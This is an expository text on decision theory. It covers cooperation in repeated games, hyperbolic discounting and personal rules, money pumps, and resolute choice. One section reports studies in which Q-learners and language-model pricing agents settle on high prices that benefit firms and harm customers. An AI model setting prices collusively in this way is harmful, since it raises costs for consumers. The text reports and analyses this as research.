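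A small simulation of the thermostat game suggests that learning can prevent a bad norm from taking hold. Each simulated prisoner followed one of four strategies: always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random, or obey the 99-degree norm. At each step, a prisoner kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked again, favoring strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every prisoner settled on 30 within 10,000 steps. But the prisoners began with random strategies, so only about a quarter obeyed the norm at first. The simulation didn't test whether prisoners who all obeyed the norm would ever abandon it.

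### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory

We can use error counting to predict cooperation if we treat whole strategies as actions. Suppose pairs from a large population play the pizza game, and each player either uses the grim trigger or always stays in. The grim trigger earns more if the share of others using it is above (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.6, that share is 2/3, so cooperation takes more errors to start than to end. At δ = 0.9, it is only 1/9, so the reverse is true. Starting and ending cooperation take equally many errors at δ = 2/3. At higher δ, cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning that the grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy. Cooperation is possible from δ = 1/2, but between 1/2 and 2/3 errors select defection.

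The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette ran an experiment, published in 2011, that separates these two thresholds. Students played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time, and after every round the game continued with probability 1/2 or 3/4. Mutual defection paid 25, a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator got 12. The payoff for mutual cooperation varied:

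| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Cooperation is an equilibrium from | Cooperation is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, when the game continued with probability 3/4, experienced students mostly cooperated if cooperation paid 40 or 48, but not if it paid 32, although cooperation is an equilibrium there too. Cooperation also failed to prevail when the continuation probability was 1/2 and the payoff was 48, although it is risk-dominant in that case. They concluded that neither being an equilibrium nor being risk-dominant is enough for cooperation to prevail. Risk dominance still predicts cooperation better than equilibrium does, and an observer who knows the subagents' payoffs and patience can use it to rule out some of the bargains that the folk theorem allows.

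### Learning algorithms

Researchers have tested similar ideas on Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation and updates it with experience. It usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes explores by choosing at random.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, had pairs of Q-learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners remembered only the previous round and never stopped exploring, so they didn't settle permanently on one equilibrium, and what matters is how much time they spent in each. Only one of the three equilibria they can learn sustains cooperation under noise. Each player cooperates if both did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. After one player defects by mistake, both defect for one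 round and then cooperate again. This isn't an equilibrium in the pizza game, because one evening of mutual defection is too mild a punishment.

Meylahn and Schäfer reason that learners abandon an equilibrium when noise reverses the order of two entries in a table, which is most likely where the entries are closest. They compare the smallest gap between entries under cooperation with the smallest gap under constant defection, and predict that the equilibrium with the larger one will dominate. For example, in one dilemma a lone defector gets 1, mutual cooperators get 0.8 each, mutual defectors get 0.1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the learners explore 10 percent of the time, the formula predicts that cooperation will dominate when δ is above about 0.54.

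The formula was tested on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. It scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always making the same prediction scores at most 0.5. It was better at predicting whether mutual defection would dominate (about 0.95) than whether mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7), because near the boundary the learners often spent time with one cooperating and the other defecting. When learning and exploration were slow, the behavior of some pairs after 200 million rounds still depended on the initial entries in their tables.

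Most research on learning algorithms of this kind concerns firms that let software set their prices. Wang and Wu apply their theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, suitable learning settings guarantee that in every stochastically stable state each firm earns more than the least profitable firm would under ordinary competition. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to a monopoly's. No firm's software is designed to maximize joint profit. The outcome benefits the firms and harms their customers, whose payoffs don't affect which states are selected.

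But high prices don't always depend on punishment. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with simulated firms that compete in pairs. Each agent combined a small language model with a Q-learning table that set the price. There were 40 runs of 8,000 rounds each. In half of them, agents kept the same competitor throughout, and in the other half they regularly switched. The experiment also varied whether agents could see each other's prices and whether they could send messages.

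Keeping the same competitor raised profits in all twenty matched pairs of runs. The average increase was 27 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 to 35 percent. When agents couldn't see their competitor's prices, they couldn't punish a price cut, yet their profits rose about as much. By the end of training, the increase was 52 percent of the gap when prices were hidden and 15 percent when they were visible, though the latter was too small to distinguish from zero.

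Arslan and colleagues suggest that two learners who meet repeatedly learn from the same sequence of prices. If one tries a high price and both profit, each raises its estimate of the action it just took, so their estimates drift upward together. Their follow-up tests supported this only in part. Another possibility is that an agent with several competitors learns to respond to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

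They also tested language models that they didn't train, but only prompted with a record of earlier rounds. When the prompt didn't include the competitor's price, two Qwen2.5 models earned more if they kept the same competitor than if they switched, by 38 and 55 percent of the gap. Models from two other families set high prices whether or not they switched competitors.

The results with hidden prices are a problem for any account that assumes the agents have reached an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that a firm's table can contain correct values for what its current strategy earns even when the firms' strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium, and gives an extra condition under which they do. With hidden prices, most of the situations where Arslan and colleagues' agents settled were not Nash equilibria. For agents that kept the same competitor, a price cut would have raised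 profit immediately and drawn no response in 80 percent of the cases tested. In those cases, there was no threat of punishment to explain the prices.

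## Personal rules as bargains among a person's selves over time

Unlike most of the subagents discussed so far, which exist at the same time, a person's selves exist one after another. The self that sets the alarm is gone before the next one switches it off, so neither can later repay or punish the other. They can still reach something like a bargain, because each self cares about what the later ones will do.

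### Why the selves disagree

A person who discounts future rewards by the same factor for each day of delay never changes plans merely because time has passed. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz drew attention to people who do change plans this way, preferring the larger of two rewards while both are far off but taking the smaller one when it comes within reach. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed in 1975 that this follows from the natural shape of discounting in animals and people. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) gives a common formula for this hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward τ days away is its face value divided by 1 + Kτ.

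Suppose K = 1 and the choice is between $100 and $180 a day later. Ten days before the first payment, the two are worth 100/11 ≈ 9 and 180/12 = 15, so the person plans to wait. On the day itself they are worth 100 and 90, so the person takes the $100. As a couple, Constantine and Patience changed their plans in the same way, although each discounted at a constant rate.

Economists often use a simpler approximation, the β–δ model, in which a self values its present and future payoffs at

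u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

If β is below 1, everything after the present immediately loses some weight, and discounting is constant from then on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the interests of later ones. In 1997, David Laibson applied it to a single person's choices.

### One lapse and the whole series

With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, a treat that adds 1 unit of utility today and subtracts 1.5 tomorrow is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 × 1.5 ≈ 0.29 to today's self, who would indulge if the choice affected nothing else. Yesterday's self valued the same treat at 0.5 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.95 × 1.5) ≈ −0.20 and wanted today's self to abstain. Each self would most like to indulge on its own day and have all later selves abstain.

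In Ainslie's account, today's self resists temptation because its choice is evidence of what the person will do later. People don't know for certain what they will do next week, and their best guide is what they have done in similar circumstances. Someone who gives in today has reason to expect to give in again, and so has less reason to hold out next time. A personal rule is a policy a person keeps because one lapse would make future lapses more likely.

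If a lapse ends the rule for good, today's self loses 0.5 × 0.425 on each later day, discounted by δ for each day of delay. With δ = 0.95, the discount factors add up to 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19, so the total loss is about 4.0. The gain from lapsing is only 0.29, so the rule holds easily. At this δ, it would hold for any β above about 0.11. The threat of permanent relapse is also harsher than necessary. Today's self would lose 0.39 from two later days of indulging, which is enough to deter a lapse, but only 0.20 from one day, which is not.

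But indulging every day is an equilibrium too. If the later selves will indulge whatever today's self does, abstaining sets no useful precedent and costs today's self 0.29. Even today's self would gain about 3.75 if all the selves abstained, but no self can bring this about alone. Many rules in between are also stable, such as indulging only on Sundays. The folk theorem establishes a similar abundance of equilibria in repeated games between separate players.

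Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015), in *Poverty and Self-Control*, apply this reading of Ainslie to saving. They treat a personal rule as a subgame-perfect equilibrium among the selves of a β–δ discounter who can borrow only so much, and ask when some rule can stop the person from running down their wealth. In the 2013 version, Bernheim and colleagues explain that there are two wealth thresholds for people of intermediate patience. Above the higher one, some rules let the person accumulate wealth without limit. Below the lower one, no rule prevents the person from spending all their liquid wealth, because someone with almost nothing saved has little to lose from aspending spree, which makes the threat of one weak. Two people with the same β and δ can therefore start with different amounts and end up looking thrifty in one case and reckless in the other, and a temporary subsidy could have a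 permanent effect.

### Would the next self believe that all is lost?

On the morning after a lapse, the person could start the rule again. Subagents have to agree to cancel a shared punishment, but here one self decides alone. That self prefers a fresh start to permanent relapse by 3.75, so the threat fails for the same reason the grim trigger does when subagents can renegotiate.

Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a test for this problem in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996). *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) explains that a strategy must be subgame-perfect and have the same continuation value after every history. If the values differed, a self facing a poor continuation would switch to the better one it would have followed after a different past. Among the strategies that meet these conditions, the test selects those with the highest value.

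Permanent relapse fails, but a milder rule for the treat passes. Suppose that after a day of abstaining the person abstains, and after a day of indulging the person indulges again with probability 0.605. Today's self then expects a lapse to set off a run of further lapses, with an expected cost of

0.5 × 0.425 × (0.575 + 0.575² + …) ≈ 0.29,

where 0.575 is 0.95 × 0.605. The cost exactly cancels the gain. The self that wakes up after a lapse faces the same calculation, so it doesn't mind whether it indulges or abstains and gains nothing from a fresh start. The pleasure of relapsing pays it for the damage that the rest of the relapse will do, much as the wronged pizza subagent gains from a repair evening. Nozawa works through an example of the same form, in which each indulgence is half the size of the one before.

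However, if relapse were slightly less likely, the rule would no longer deter the first lapse, and if it were slightly more likely, the next self would rather abstain. A person is unlikely to set the probability of relapse at 0.605 just by resolving to. The test shows that a person can keep a rule without believing that a lapse would lead to total collapse, but it is a poor description of how people do so.

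### Protecting one's reputation with oneself

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, avoid the problem by treating a lapse as evidence of how strong a person's will is. They object that an infinitely repeated game among selves has infinitely many equilibria and relies on threats that a person could renegotiate internally. In their model, people are uncertain about their own willpower. They discover it when tempted but can't accurately recall the feeling afterwards, so they have to infer their willpower from what they did.

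For example, a writer decides each morning of a weekend whether to work. Taking the day off is worth 2, starting work and giving up at lunchtime is worth 3, and finishing is worth 8.5 but takes an afternoon's effort with a disutility of 3. When the time comes, that effort feels like 6 to a weak-willed writer with β = 0.5 and like 5 to a strong-willed writer with β = 0.6. Finishing gains 5.5 over giving up, so on Sunday, with no later day's work to protect, the weak-willed writer gives up and the strong-willed one finishes.

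On Sunday morning the writer doesn't know whether they will be weak-willed or strong-willed after lunch. A day off is worth 2, but temptation makes it feel like 3.33. Starting work is worth 3 if the writer turns out to be weak-willed and 5.5 if strong-willed, so the writer starts only if they think the chance of being strong-willed is at least 13 percent.

Now suppose the writer begins the weekend more confident than that but is in fact weak-willed. Giving up on Saturday afternoon would feel like a gain of 0.5. But a writer who remembered giving up would recognize the weakness and take Sunday off, which is worth 2, instead of doing half a day's work, which is worth 3. With δ = 0.95, the weak-willed writer finishes on Saturday if the chance of remembering a lapse is above about 53 percent. Recording lapses in a diary can therefore strengthen a person's will without restricting what they can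 do.

Strict parents or employers can have the opposite effect, because someone forced to behave well learns nothing about their own will. Bénabou and Tirole show that a person with too little confidence to try alone may then never find out how strong their will is, and may come to depend on outside control.

The same mechanism can make people too strict with themselves. Suppose finishing is sometimes much harder, for example because the writer is ill. A rule with sensible exceptions may be stable if the writer can later tell a genuine excuse from an invented one, but not if every excuse will look doubtful in retrospect. In one equilibrium, the strong-willed keep working when they ought to stop, for fear of looking weak to themselves, while the weak-willed give up anyway, so the rule's rigidity does only harm. Bénabou and Tirole compare this to the behaviour of misers, workaholics and anorexics,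 and find it more likely when self-confidence is low.

### Experiments on bundling

If people see today's choice as one of a series, they should be more patient when they know that the choice will recur. Bénabou and Tirole describe a 2001 test of this by Kirby and Guastello. For each participant, the experimenters first found a smaller sum that the person would choose today over a larger sum in six days, but not if both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants that the same choice would come up five times, ten days apart. Participants could still choose differently each time, but 33 percent switched to the larger sum. When the instructions added that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, 46 percent switched, a difference that could easily be chance. When the first choice fixed all five, 84 percent switched.

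The last result can occur without a personal rule. In the example with $100 and $180, five such choices ten days apart are together worth about 120 if the person always takes the smaller sum and 123 if the person always waits. A hyperbolic discounter who has to choose once for the whole series will therefore wait. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, let rats choose between sugar solution at once and sugar solution after three seconds, and the rats tolerated the delay better when each press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row. Because these choices were binding for the whole series, evidence for personal rules has to come from people who could still choose differently later.

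In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues gave 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one, and paid them what they chose. One group chose freely each time, a second heard a suggestion to treat the choices as a series, and in the third each person's first choice determined the rest. Smokers chose the larger, later sum more often when the experimenters suggested or imposed the link, and increasingly so with experience. Non-smokers showed neither effect. The researchers had expected linking the choices to affect non-smokers less, because they thought non-smokers already treat such choices as a series. The comparison is rough because the 60 participants were split across six combinations of smoking status and choice condition.

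Ainslie and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the study of smokers, later criticized both experiments. Kirby and Guastello never offered the later choices, and they presented the hypothesis to some participants as fact. The study of smokers adjusted its offers based on people's earlier answers, which can reward misleading answers.

Their own experiment had 230 students choose between a sum of money and a larger one 28 days later. Some made a single choice, and others made two or three at once, with the choices dated 35 days apart. They estimated that constant discounting best described 29.5 percent of the single choices and 73.7 percent of the choices in free series of three. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 7 to 82 percentage points. For series of two, their estimates imply a share of only about 50 percent. Discount rates didn't change significantly, so the students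 became more consistent but not clearly more patient.

This experiment also leaves out the hardest part of keeping a rule, because the students made all the choices in a series on the same day and no later self had a chance to break the rule. The temptation was slight, too. For the single choices, Ainslie and colleagues estimated β at 0.97, compared with 0.5 in the example of the treat.

Other work suggests that people often fail to connect their choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman gave people several related decisions at once, such as dividing money between two sets of investments. 73 percent of subjects were best described as treating each decision separately, and 14 percent as treating the decisions as a whole. These decisions weren't about temptation, but the result still makes it risky to assume that people see a series of choices wherever an economist does.

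### A bargain or an intention?

Some philosophers think the whole picture of bargaining selves is mistaken. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards. As a general policy, this person prefers one glass to two, but in the middle of dinner prefers two just this once. Bratman asks how it could be rational to refuse the second glass while preferring it.

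Bratman offers two answers, neither of which depends on a prediction about tomorrow's dinner. The first is that a lasting policy organizes a person's thought and action over time, so it has a better claim than a passing preference to represent where the person stands. The second is that someone who makes plans normally cares how they will later see what they did. If they know they would regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it, the momentary preference can lose its usual authority.

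Richard Holton similarly describes weakness of will as being too ready to abandon a resolution. In his view, a resolution is an intention formed to withstand later temptation, and keeping it takes effort that people can run out of. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise two difficulties along these lines for the precedent account. It is unclear why anyone would resist a temptation that will never recur, such as an unusual one-night stand, or why resisting should feel like work if it is the better option once one counts the whole series. The notes also cite experiments in which willpower seemed to tire like a muscle, though large replications have since found little or no such effect.

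Ainslie can answer the first difficulty by widening the series. A person may treat a one-off temptation as a test of whether they are faithful, or whether they keep their word at all. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any act belongs to some series. Ainslie (2012) also argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that a resolution must survive reconsideration. This fairly challenges any theory on which people succeed by not reconsidering. Bratman's appeal to regret meets the challenge, because it applies even when the person has stopped to think.

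The precedent account better explains why people argue with themselves about exceptions. Someone who tells themselves that New Year's Eve doesn't count is trying to have the drink without setting a precedent. A drinker who wants to avoid such arguments may choose never to drink. But the bargain also requires something like an intention, because both abstaining and indulging are equilibria in the example of the treat, and a resolution gives the later selves a reason to expect one of them. The two accounts make different predictions mainly about a person who is sure that a lapse would change nothing later. If that person still refuses the second glass, the refusal can't be a bargain with future selves.

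### What an observer would infer

An observer who saw a person refuse the treat every day could describe them with one ordinary utility function and constant discounting. With β = 1, the treat gives a benefit of 1 and a discounted harm of 1.5 × 0.95 = 1.425, so refusing it is better. If another person with the same tastes were in the bad equilibrium, the observer would conclude that they enjoyed the treat more or minded its effects less. Both descriptions would predict daily behaviour well but misstate what the two people want.

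The error becomes clear if the treat is one day worth 2 instead of 1 and nothing else changes. A consistent discounter would take it, since 2 is more than 1.425. A person with a rule would refuse any treat worth up to 4.75 if taking it counted as a lapse, because the rule protects later days worth about 4.0. To the observer, this person seems to care more about the future than the present. Bénabou and Tirole make the same point about compulsive people, who behave as though β were above 1 because they fear that it is low. But if the person with the rule decides that a special occasion doesn't count, they will accept even the ordinary treat, so the observer can't predict the choice without knowing how the person classifies the day.

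Bénabou and Tirole describe experiments that found signs of this excessive strictness. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson asked people which lottery prize they would want. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value. Someone with a single utility function over what they finally consume would take the cash, since it could buy the same luxury. Those who chose the luxury said they would have spent the money on something sensible like the rent.

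After a lapse, the observer has to know a hidden state to predict what the person will do, as with the pizza subagents. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the hidden state is the person's confidence in their own will, which can take any value between 0 and 1 and depends on which lapses the person remembers. The person's underlying preferences stay the same.

Market data may not reveal conflict between a person's selves. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, shows in a model without uncertainty that the prices of assets people can resell don't reveal whether their preferences are consistent over time, because arbitrage links the prices either way. A better test is the price of assets that commit their owner, since a person whose selves disagree may pay extra for an investment that their later self can't sell.

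## Money pumps against myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents

A person who expects to be tempted tomorrow can ignore the problem, allow for it or resolve to overcome it. Decision theorists distinguish the same three approaches to any series of choices:

- A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last.
- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last choice, uses that to predict the choice before, and continues back to the present.
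- A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and then follows it, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice and considered it better than sophistication.

The scholar who paid the dean preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson also gives a simpler version, in which the agent pays only for the last swap:

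```
Swap A for C?
├─ no: A
└─ yes: swap C for B?
   ├─ no: C
   └─ yes: swap B for A − $20?
      ├─ no: B
      └─ yes: A − $20
```

The scholar prefers A − $20 to B, and C to A − $20. A myopic scholar accepts all three offers and ends up paying $20 for the contract they started with. A sophisticated scholar foresees that they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would lead to A − $20. They would therefore refuse the second offer and keep C. Since they also prefer C to A, they accept the first offer and get C for nothing.

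A resolute scholar needs a plan, but no contract is best because each one loses to another. One rule that Gustafsson considers excludes an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. Here the rule excludes only A − $20, because A beats both it and B, the only option it beats. The scholar can aim for any of the three contracts, as long as they keep to the plan. Someone who uses the same rule but makes a new plan at each offer can still lose money. They may plan to get B, but once they have it, A is no longer available and they prefer A − $20 to B.

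### Pumps that foresight doesn't stop

Results like this led many philosophers to think that cyclic preferences were safe for anyone who looked ahead, but Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that they aren't if the exploiter is persistent. Suppose the dean makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that the scholar refuses. The result then depends only on how many offers the scholar accepts: none leaves them with A, one gives C, two give B, and three give A − $20. The scholar prefers each of these to the one before it. They will accept the last offer whatever they did earlier, so accepting the second offer means making one more swap in total than refusing it would, and they accept. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. A sophisticated scholar therefore makes all three swaps, even though they foresee ending up with A − $20.

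This argument relies on a disputed feature of backward induction. The scholar must expect to choose rationally even after a refusal that would itself have been irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the difficulty with a different order of offers:

```
Take A − $20 now?
├─ yes: A − $20
└─ no: swap A for B?
   ├─ yes: B
   └─ no: swap A for C?
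      ├─ yes: C
      └─ no: A
```

The scholar would take C at the last offer. They foresee this, so they would take B at the second offer, because they prefer B to C. The first offer is then a choice between A − $20 and B, so they pay $20 to keep A, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

The argument doesn't require the scholar to trust that they will choose rationally after an irrational choice. Suppose they could reach the third offer by rational choices alone. They would take C there, so refusing B at the second offer would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose they could reach the second offer by rational choices alone. They would take B, so refusing A − $20 at the first offer would have been irrational, which is again a contradiction. Gustafsson extends the tree so that the scholar pays over $1,000,000, assuming that adding the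 same payment to every contract doesn't change the scholar's preferences between them.

Rabinowicz doesn't think that such pumps prove cyclic preferences irrational, and compares them to a case about beliefs. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason to distrust the beliefs they will have afterwards, yet this distrust lets a persistent bookmaker make a guaranteed profit by betting with them before and after the brainwashing. Rabinowicz acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the scholar in the money pump doesn't expect their preferences to get worse.

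### Sticking to the plan

In the second tree, a resolute scholar can refuse all three offers and keep A for free. But the last choice is between A and C, and the scholar prefers C. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to choose against what one prefers, all things considered, at the moment of choice. The plan was meant to avoid losing $20, and that risk is gone by the third offer.

McClennen answers that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so by the third offer the scholar prefers A to C. Gustafsson replies that if people have to give up their cyclic preferences to escape the pump, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. The scholar might instead make later swaps impossible, for instance by signing away the right to make them. But the tree doesn't include that option, and it could cost more than $20.

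Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness, regarding it as a form of self-control that people have in different degrees and can improve with training. A resolute agent still has to decide at each offer whether to continue, so it faces the same decision tree as other agents. A person who lacks resoluteness can still choose rationally at each moment. Rabinowicz suggests choosing the best plan among those one expects to carry out, which gives resolute people more plans to choose from without requiring anyone to be resolute.

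The economist Mark Machina defended a different reason to take the past into account, which is that a risk can matter even after it is over. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. If only what could still happen mattered, the mother would want to toss again, because she prefers a toss to choosing either child. But Benjamin has already had his chance, which seems a good reason to keep to the result.

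Gustafsson replies that if the mother cares about fairness, getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one. The same reply applies to subagents who toss a coin for a prize. One could try to defend the scholar similarly, by saying that they prefer B to "A − $20 when A was available for free". Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. The reply therefore needs a limit on what people may reasonably care about, and Gustafsson accepts that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The sunk-cost argument is more convincing against the scholar than against subagents who care whether one of them broke a promise, since a broken promise can affect how they should treat each other next.

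A principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability underlies the dispute. It holds that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. More exactly, agents may remember the offers they refused, but that memory can't make any remaining option more or less rational.

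### An apple, an orange and a missing cent

The money pump for incomplete preferences needs only two offers. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against an orange, and still can't when either one comes with the loss of a cent, but does prefer an apple to an apple with a cent less.

```
Swap the apple for the orange?
├─ no: apple
└─ yes: swap the orange for the apple − 1¢?
   ├─ no: orange
   └─ yes: apple − 1¢
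```

A myopic agent might accept both offers and end up a cent poorer, since neither offer leaves it with something it likes less than what it gave up. But its preferences don't require it to accept either one. If it keeps the orange, the exploiter has only swapped one fruit for another. In the contract pumps, by contrast, the scholar strictly prefers to go along at every step.

A sophisticated agent can't predict what it would do at the second offer, because either choice is acceptable there. If it is cautious, it refuses the first swap, because the swap could leave it with the apple − 1¢, which is worse than the apple, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the apple. A resolute agent can plan to end up with either whole fruit and stick to that plan. A committee with vetoes, like the one that held a pizza, refuses the first swap because one member objects.

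Gustafsson then uses the sophisticated agent's caution against it. It starts with the apple again:

```
Take the apple − 1¢ now?
├─ yes: apple − 1¢
└─ no: take the apple − 2¢?
   ├─ yes: apple − 2¢
   └─ no: swap the apple for the orange?
      ├─ yes: orange
      └─ no: swap the apple for the orange − 1¢?
         ├─ yes: orange − 1¢
         └─ no: apple
```

At the last offer, the agent might accept or refuse. If it refused the orange at the third offer, it might end up with the orange − 1¢ and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the orange, so it would take the orange. At the second offer, it can't rank the apple − 2¢ against the orange, so it might take either. If it refused the first offer, it might then end up with the apple − 2¢ and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the apple − 1¢. It therefore takes the apple − 1¢ and pays a cent for an apple it could have kept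 for free.

### Never take less than you turned down

Elliott Thornley proposes a simple policy that protects an agent from both fruit pumps. The agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-offer tree, an agent that has given up the apple won't accept the apple − 1¢, so it keeps the orange. In the longer tree, it won't take the apple − 2¢ after refusing the apple − 1¢, or the orange − 1¢ after refusing the orange. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the apple or the orange with no money lost. Neither is worse than the apple − 1¢, and the apple is better, so the agent has no reason to pay.

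Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has only Y and Z left. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent strictly prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that turning down X led only to worse options, so it would have kept X and never faced this conflict.

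This argument depends on transitivity. A scholar with cyclic preferences could also escape the second contract pump by following the policy. But by the last offer they would already have turned down B, so they would have to refuse C, which they consider worse than B, and keep A, even though they prefer C to A. Like resolute choice, the policy would protect them only by making them choose against a preference.

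Gustafsson rejects a closely related rule, which tells agents to follow their plan unless they prefer to depart from it. If rationality required this, it would block the argument for completeness. But Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the apple − 1¢ once the whole apple is gone, and thinks the first swap would be irrational even for someone certain of keeping the orange. Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy still loses nothing.

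*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule of this kind. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. The article distinguishes unexploitable agents, whose preferences never force them into a sure loss, from opportunistic agents, which never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. A committee with vetoes can be unexploitable without being opportunistic, like the traders who each vetoed half of a deal that would have brought them two extra peppers.

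When nothing is uncertain, even myopic agents are unexploitable, provided that their preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Opportunism requires planning. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that agents who follow the new rule achieve it if they use backward induction, even under uncertainty. Agents who choose the best-looking plan afresh at each step also achieve it, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. Backward induction with an ordinary rule for incomplete preferences doesn't guarantee opportunism, because that rule compares only the options at hand and can miss that one of them is worse than something the agent gave up earlier.

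This protection requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, though it can forget any option that was worse than another one it also turned down. Offered a choice between the orange and the apple − 1¢, the agent may take either if it hasn't turned anything down before, but only the orange if it has just turned down the apple. The menu is the same in both cases, so the agent's choices don't fit a single utility function over fruit and money, even though it is never money-pumped.

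*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* addresses the worry that such an agent will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. It compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both options were open when it chose. The paper also proves that, for agents that don't know which choices lie ahead, some preference gaps remain however many choices they face. A comment on the paper objects that the rule simply moves all the narrowing to the first step. An observer would therefore find most of the evidence of incompleteness in what the agent does at the start, or would have done if it had started differently.

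### Selves who accept limited sacrifices

Foresight can also lead an agent to pass up a sure gain even when its preferences have neither cycles nor gaps. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) gives an example with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Red has a known chance of 1/3, but a person who dislikes unknown odds may treat black and yellow as if each had a chance of, say, 1/5.

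Someone will toss a fair coin to pick a colour, black for heads and yellow for tails, and then draw a ball. With a bonus of 1 unit for illustration, the person's options are:

- Before the toss, they can take a bet that pays 100 if the ball has the coin's colour, plus 1 whatever happens.
- If they wait, they can bet after the toss on the coin's colour, for 100 plus 2 whatever happens.
- If they wait, they can instead bet on red, for 100 and no bonus.

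Before the toss, the coin's colour has a chance of exactly 1/3 whatever the mixture. After the toss, the colour is known to be black or yellow, and its odds are unknown. The person would then value a bet on it at 20 + 2 = 22 and a bet on red at about 33.3, so they would choose red. A sophisticated person foresees this and values waiting at 33.3. They value the early bet at 34.3, so they take it. But waiting and then betting on the coin's colour would have paid exactly 1 more, however the coin landed and whichever ball was drawn.

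Jaffray treats resolute choice as cooperation between the person's successive selves. In the least demanding version, each self only has to choose a move that belongs to at least one undominated plan. This prevents money pumps and stops the person from paying to avoid information. The selves can still end up following a dominated plan, however, if they combine moves from different undominated plans.

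A stronger procedure starts with a list of undominated plans, which the person finds by maximizing expected gain under various probabilities, and then works backwards through the tree. Each self accepts a plan from the list if it is worth at most a fixed amount less than the best plan that self could count on. In the example, the self after the toss has to give up about 11.3 to bet on the coin's colour. If it will give up that much, the first self gets its favourite plan. Otherwise the first self has to settle for waiting and betting on red, which is also undominated but is worth 1 less to it than the early bet. The procedure fails if every plan on the list requires some self to give up more than the fixed amount.

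To explain why a later self might make the sacrifice, Jaffray points out that the selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. But the self that gives up 11.3 gets nothing in return, unlike a pizza subagent that makes a trip today because it expects a favour tomorrow.

### Charging two subagents for their own penance

Rabinowicz mentions a case that is closer to a composite agent. A wife and husband own things in common but trade separately. She prefers y to x and x to z, and he prefers z to y. Starting from x, a trader can charge her to swap x for y, charge him to swap y for z, and charge her again to swap z for x. Neither has cyclic preferences, and both may know exactly what is happening. Rabinowicz thinks that better coordination would help them but that neither is rationally required to coordinate.

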